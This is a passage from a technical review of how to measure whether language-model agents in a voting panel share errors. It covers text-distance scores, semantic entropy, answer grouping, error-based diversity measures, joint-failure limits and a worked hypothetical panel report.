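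Shared errors were measured on ten separate tests by counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer, beyond what chance and tempting wrong options would explain. The table gives the rank correlations between distance and shared errors, averaged over the tests. A negative value means that models with more distant texts shared fewer errors.

| | Adjusted for the models' accuracy | Also adjusted for the other distance |
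|---|---|---|
| **Compression distance** | −0.148 | −0.216 |
| **Embedding distance** | −0.019 | +0.160 |

Compression distance was somewhat informative about shared errors. The measure of shared errors fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs of models to 0.086 for the most distant. With embedding distance, it hardly changed, from 0.141 to 0.139. The two distances ranked the pairs in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.79, so one text score can be informative when a closely related one is not. But even compression distance had a correlation of only −0.216 with shared errors, which is too weak for a developer to judge a particular pair with any confidence.

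Other studies measure errors without scoring the text. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines two judges trained from one Qwen model with only the random seed changed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge increased the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters that share a model, tools and context and differ only in persona. The characters were equally accurate and noticeably different to talk to, but they gave much the same core advice and differed mainly in what they added to it. The study reports no diversity score, and equal accuracy does not show whether the characters failed on the same questions.

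Tieman and Markou suggest comparing whole configurations, including each agent's instructions, memory and tools. Their experiment used models without any of these, so it does not show whether compression distance would still predict shared errors among agents that differ only in their prompts.

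## Measuring conclusions and errors instead of wording

To find out whether agents fail together, a developer can compare their conclusions or errors instead of their wording. Comparing conclusions requires a reliable way to extract each agent's answer and recognise equivalent answers. Measuring errors also requires questions with known answers, preferably a few hundred.

### Finding each agent's conclusion

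If the agents end with a letter or a number in a fixed format, a short program can extract the conclusion, but even this step can fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, first graded answers with a program that looked for the first letter. The program misgraded models that wrote long answers, and its accuracy figure for Llama-4-Maverick was off by 26 percentage points. When Douven asked 15 models for probabilities, Gemini Flash at first gave no readable number on 88% of the questions. A developer who counted unreadable answers as separate conclusions would record disagreement that did not exist.

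Extracting conclusions from longer answers requires a language model. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended questions on subjects such as religion and social norms. A model then listed the opinions in each answer, leaving out facts, self-descriptions and social remarks such as "I agree with your point". People checked 398 of the extracted opinions and found 98.2% accurate.

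Yao's experiment also tested personas on each of seven models. Assigning a one-sentence occupation, such as elementary school teacher, spread the opinions further apart than using no persona. Adding age, race and location did not consistently increase the spread, and raising the temperature had almost no effect. Personas can therefore change what a model's answers assert as well as their style. However, Yao measured the spread with embeddings of the extracted opinions, so wording may still affect the results, and questions of opinion have no errors to count.

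### Semantic entropy

Once the conclusions are available, the developer has to decide which ones are equivalent. Semantic entropy does this by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it to find questions on which a model makes up arbitrary answers:

1. Sample several answers to the question from one model. Farquhar and colleagues use ten.
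2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgement, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is a group's share of the answers.

If the model's token probabilities are available, they can replace the simple shares, but the two versions perform about equally well.

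The jacket panel gave three answers of $96 and one of $100, so its semantic entropy is 0.56. The exponential of that entropy is 1.75, the same effective number of conclusions that the Vendi Score gives with the same-conclusion kernel. A simpler alternative is the disagreement rate, the share of pairs with different conclusions, which is 3 out of 6 here.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy detects errors on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average. Entropy computed from the exact wording scored 0.691, because it also rises when a model phrases one answer in many ways.

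Varied conclusions are therefore often a sign of error. But Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not detect mistakes a model makes consistently, such as those caused by a misconception in its training data.

### Where grouping goes wrong

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that splitting equivalent answers into separate groups exaggerates disagreement, while merging different answers hides it. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of splitting in which a model was asked when a television company launched its digital service and answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The program put the year and the full date in separate groups, although the difference probably did not matter to the person asking.

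The usual tools for grouping answers by meaning tend to make different mistakes. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested them on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. A general sentence encoder gave an average similarity of 0.91 to answers that contradicted each other on the key fact, so it would tend to group them together. Models trained to detect implication gave only 0.29 to correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming the capital of France, so they would tend to treat them as different answers.

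Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder that takes the question and an answer together as input. They trained it to give pairs of correct answers similar embeddings, and to give correct and incorrect answers dissimilar ones. With this encoder, the best method for detecting errors reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method. For a panel, it also matters whether two wrong agents gave the same wrong answer, but the training included no pairs in which both answers were wrong.

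On short factual answers, grouping by implication is fairly accurate. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy on 100 questions with ten responses each. Most of the mistakes were separating responses that all meant "I don't know." *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 pairs that a program had merged by this method and found that 8% clearly should not have been merged. On the same two question sets, replacing exact matching with grouping by implication made every agreement-based method slightly worse at detecting errors. A developer whose agents give short answers may therefore do just as well with exact matching on cleaned-up text.

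Some answers have no single correct grouping. *Calibrated?* (2026) makes this point about medical questions. Its own instructions to the model are to group answers that recommend the same class of drug and to separate answers that recommend different drugs, but two drugs of the same class fit both rules. The developer has to choose the level of detail before scoring, based on which differences would change the panel's decision.

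### Differences that matter to a user

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tests how many different answers a model can offer. It counts two responses as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. They give the classifier's accuracy on the other 100 as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

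The score, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k responses. Across ten responses, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 groups and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers printed in the paper, with different wording each time. The varied wording would raise a word-based score but should not raise distinct_k.

However, a difference between responses can be useful to a reader without changing the vote, as when a second method of solving a problem leads to the same answer. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, therefore define meaningful differences separately for eight types of task. Under their definitions, the creative elements of a riddle should vary, solutions to a mathematics problem may vary in method but not in answer, and responses to a factual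 question with one right answer should not vary at all.

To test these definitions, 11 people judged whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Jain and colleagues compared the majority judgement with several automatic measures, including language models that they had told what counts as a difference for each task:

| Measure | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, questions with one right answer |
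|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| **Embedding distance** | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| **NoveltyBench classifier** | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| **Language models with task definitions** | 0.90–0.94 | 1.00 |

The last column is the most relevant to a voting panel, but it covers only 15 pairs. The study also left out mathematics problems because the judges lacked the training to assess them. Still, the study suggests that a language model can compare conclusions much better than a general text score can, if its instructions state what to compare.

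Jain and colleagues also found that asking for variety can produce wrong answers. When a question had only one right answer, general requests for different or diverse responses produced about two different answers among five responses, so at least one had to be wrong. Requests that specified the task kept the responses of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude to a single answer.

### Counting only valid outputs

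A model can also increase its diversity score by producing unusable responses. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, avoid this by counting distinct meanings only among valid outputs:

effective semantic diversity = number of distinct meanings among valid outputs / total number of outputs

They tested the measure on 108 programming tasks that specify the input but leave the program's purpose open. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on all the inputs. If six of ten programs are valid and have three different meanings among them, the score is 3/10, or 0.3.

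A Llama 3.1 base model appeared more diverse by embedding distance than versions trained further on human preferences, although very few of the base model's programs were valid. The preference-trained models scored higher on effective semantic diversity because they produced many more valid programs, even though those programs were less varied.

A second version of the measure averages over pairs of programs and can give a very different result. It counts a valid and an invalid program as different. If five of ten programs behave identically and the other five crash, 25 of the 45 pairs count as different, so the score is 0.56, compared with 0.1 for the version based on counting.

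For a panel that answers questions, a similar check could exclude responses with no readable answer but keep those with wrong answers. If the check also required correctness, all the remaining responses to a question with one right answer would have the same conclusion, leaving no differences in conclusions to measure.

### Disagreement among wrong answers

Phi cannot be calculated from the agents' conclusions alone, even if they are extracted and grouped perfectly, because the same answers can be right under one answer key and wrong under another. Suppose three agents all answer the same seven of ten multiple-choice questions correctly, and each agent gives a different answer on each of the remaining three questions. Whether choosing among those differing answers can help also depends on the answer key.

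If all the agents' answers to those three questions are wrong, phi is 1 for every pair, and no method of choosing among the answers can help. If a different agent is right on each of the three questions, phi is 0.38, and every question has a correct answer from at least one agent.

### An audit of five error-based measures

A developer with an answer key can fill in the two-by-two table of right and wrong answers for every pair of agents. Several diversity measures use this table, and Kim examined whether they help predict the benefit of voting. Kim used answers to a multiple-choice test to study all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four models from a pool of 30. For each group, Kim calculated the voting gain, which is the accuracy of the majority vote minus that of the group's best member.

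The next table shows how five measures correlated with the voting gain in groups of three. The last column adjusts for the best member's accuracy and the group's average accuracy.

| Measure | What it measures | Unadjusted | Adjusted for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict diversity** | Questions on which at least one of a pair is wrong | −0.650 | +0.339 |
| **Disagreement** | Questions on which exactly one of a pair is wrong | −0.667 | +0.292 |
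| **Double fault** | Questions on which both are wrong | −0.449 | −0.432 |
| **Jaccard overlap** | Double fault divided by strict diversity | +0.537 | −0.226 |
| **Focal diversity** | How seldom other members fail when one member fails | −0.537 | +0.049 |

Without the adjustment, diversity appears to harm a vote and overlapping errors appear to help it, because most of these measures also reflect how accurate the models are. The clearest case is strict diversity. Its correlation with the average error rate was 0.991, so a developer who selected models for high strict diversity would in effect be selecting inaccurate ones.

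Double fault was the only measure whose correlation with the gain from voting had the same sign in every analysis. Voting tended to help less when two models shared more errors than their accuracy would suggest. The correlation ranged from −0.18 to −0.57, depending on the models, questions and method of adjustment. The adjusted result for strict diversity was less stable and fell from +0.339 to +0.092 when Kim used a more flexible adjustment.

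Developers can calculate the double-fault rate from the average accuracy and the disagreement rate, so reporting both rates does not provide independent confirmation of either one.

The majority vote beat the best member in only 9.98% of the groups of three. Choosing the best member on the same questions used for the comparison gives it an advantage, so Kim also chose it on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. The share then rose to 18.71%. In every group, other members correctly answered some questions that the best member missed, but this usually did not make the vote more accurate than the best member. Double fault was also poor at identifying the few groups where the vote won, scoring 0.597 where guessing scores 0.5.

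Kim's audit did not test text scores or agents that share one model. Such agents may be closer in accuracy, which would make the best one easier to beat, but they usually share more errors, which would make a vote less useful. The 9.98% therefore can't be used as an estimate for agents that share a model. The audit also kept only the 356 of 500 questions that all the models answered readably. The dropped questions were harder, with an average accuracy of 66% compared with 79% for the rest.

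### When every agent is wrong

Averages over pairs leave out something that matters for larger panels. Here are two panels of three agents, each answering four yes-or-no questions:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong agents in panel X** | A | B | C | A, B and C |
| **Wrong agents in panel Y** | none | A and B | A and C | B and C |

In both panels, every agent is wrong on two questions, every pair has one double fault, and phi is 0 for every pair. Yet panel X's vote is right on three questions and panel Y's on only one. All the agents are wrong together on one question in panel X and on none in panel Y.

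Chen defines β as the rate at which all members are wrong and proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine it for three or more models. If a method always returns one of the members' answers, as a vote does, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. Panel Y shows that this limit may be far above the accuracy a vote achieves. The limit does not apply to a method that can write a new answer.

Chen gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. The gap between observed and predicted failures was absent for pairs and grew with the number of models, so what pairwise correlations leave out may matter less for a panel of three than for a panel of thirty.

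The measured rate of joint failure, β, also limits how much a vote could gain. With 17 joint failures in 330 problems, the 95% interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. If β is 3.0%, the lower end, no method that selects among the models' answers could be right more than 97.0% of the time. The best single model was right 83.6% of the time, so the largest possible gain is about 13 percentage points. A developer can make this calculation before building a system to combine the answers.

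Another of Chen's experiments does include repeated runs of one model. Errors in those runs had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. When each panel had three answers, the panel of different models was more accurate than the panel of repeated runs by an average of 2.7 points.

### Learning weights from past errors

A developer with enough questions whose answers are known can also learn how much weight to give each agent. Douven trained a simple statistical model on 160 resolved prediction-market questions to combine the probability estimates of 15 language models. Douven then tested it on 94 later questions, whose outcomes the language models could not have seen in training.

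The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.482 with the independence of its errors and at −0.075 with its individual performance. Douven concludes that the learned weights favoured models whose errors differed from the others'. This result supports measuring errors across questions and shows that the most useful member of a panel need not be the most accurate.

The evidence is limited, though. With only 15 models, a rank correlation of 0.482 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nine of the weights were negative, so a high estimate from one of those models lowered the combined estimate. The weighted combination had an average squared error of 0.241, clearly better than the plain average's 0.313 but hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making overconfident estimates more cautious.

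### A worked report for one panel

These measurements are more informative together. Suppose a developer gives three agents built on one model different personas and has them answer 200 multiple-choice questions separately. For comparison, three runs of the same model with one plain prompt answer the same questions. The developer then takes five steps for each panel:

1. Compute a text score for each question and average the results, recording the encoder and any kernel.
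2. Extract the conclusions, group equivalent ones, and find the share of pairs that disagree. Check a sample of the groups by hand.
3. Mark the answers and find each pair's double-fault rate. Multiply the two agents' error rates to get the rate expected if their errors were independent.
4. Count the questions on which all the agents are wrong.
5. Compare the majority vote with the best agent.

The results might look like this:

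| | Plain prompt | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean pairwise cosine distance** | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| **Pairs with different conclusions** | 14.0% | 19.3% |
| **Average double-fault rate** | 24.0% | 21.7% |
| **Double-fault rate expected under independence** | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| **Questions on which all three are wrong** | 22.0% | 19.0% |
| **Accuracy of the best agent** | 70.5% | 72.0% |
| **Accuracy of the majority vote** | 72.0% | 73.0% |

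From the cosine distances, the developer can say only that the personas made the responses more varied according to this encoder.

The disagreement rate supports the stronger statement that the agents with personas reached different conclusions more often. Across 200 questions with three pairs each, 116 of the 600 pairs disagreed. Suppose that both agents were wrong in 24 of these 116 pairs, so their disagreement added variety but no right answer. The developer would have needed an answer key to separate these 24 pairs from the other 92.

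With personas, the double-fault rate is about 2.5 times what it would be for independent agents of the same accuracy, so the agents' errors are far from independent. The rate is 2.3 points lower than with the plain prompt, but this is weak evidence that the personas helped, because a rate near 22% measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Testing both panels on the same questions reduces the uncertainty in the difference. The developer can estimate that uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole questions and recomputing both rates.

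The all-wrong rate limits the accuracy that any method of choosing among these answers could reach on the 200 questions. With personas, the limit is 81%. The vote reached 73%, so a better method could in principle add up to 8 percentage points, but only if the developer finds a way to recognise the right answer when most agents are wrong.

The vote beat the best agent by 1 point (two questions) with personas and by 1.5 points (three questions) with the plain prompt. These gains are too small to show that either vote is reliably better than its best agent, or that personas increased the gain. As in Kim's audit, it would be fairer to choose the best agent on separate questions.

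The test questions should also have the same format as the panel's real work. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right with the options, but all the models got the same 10 questions wrong without them.
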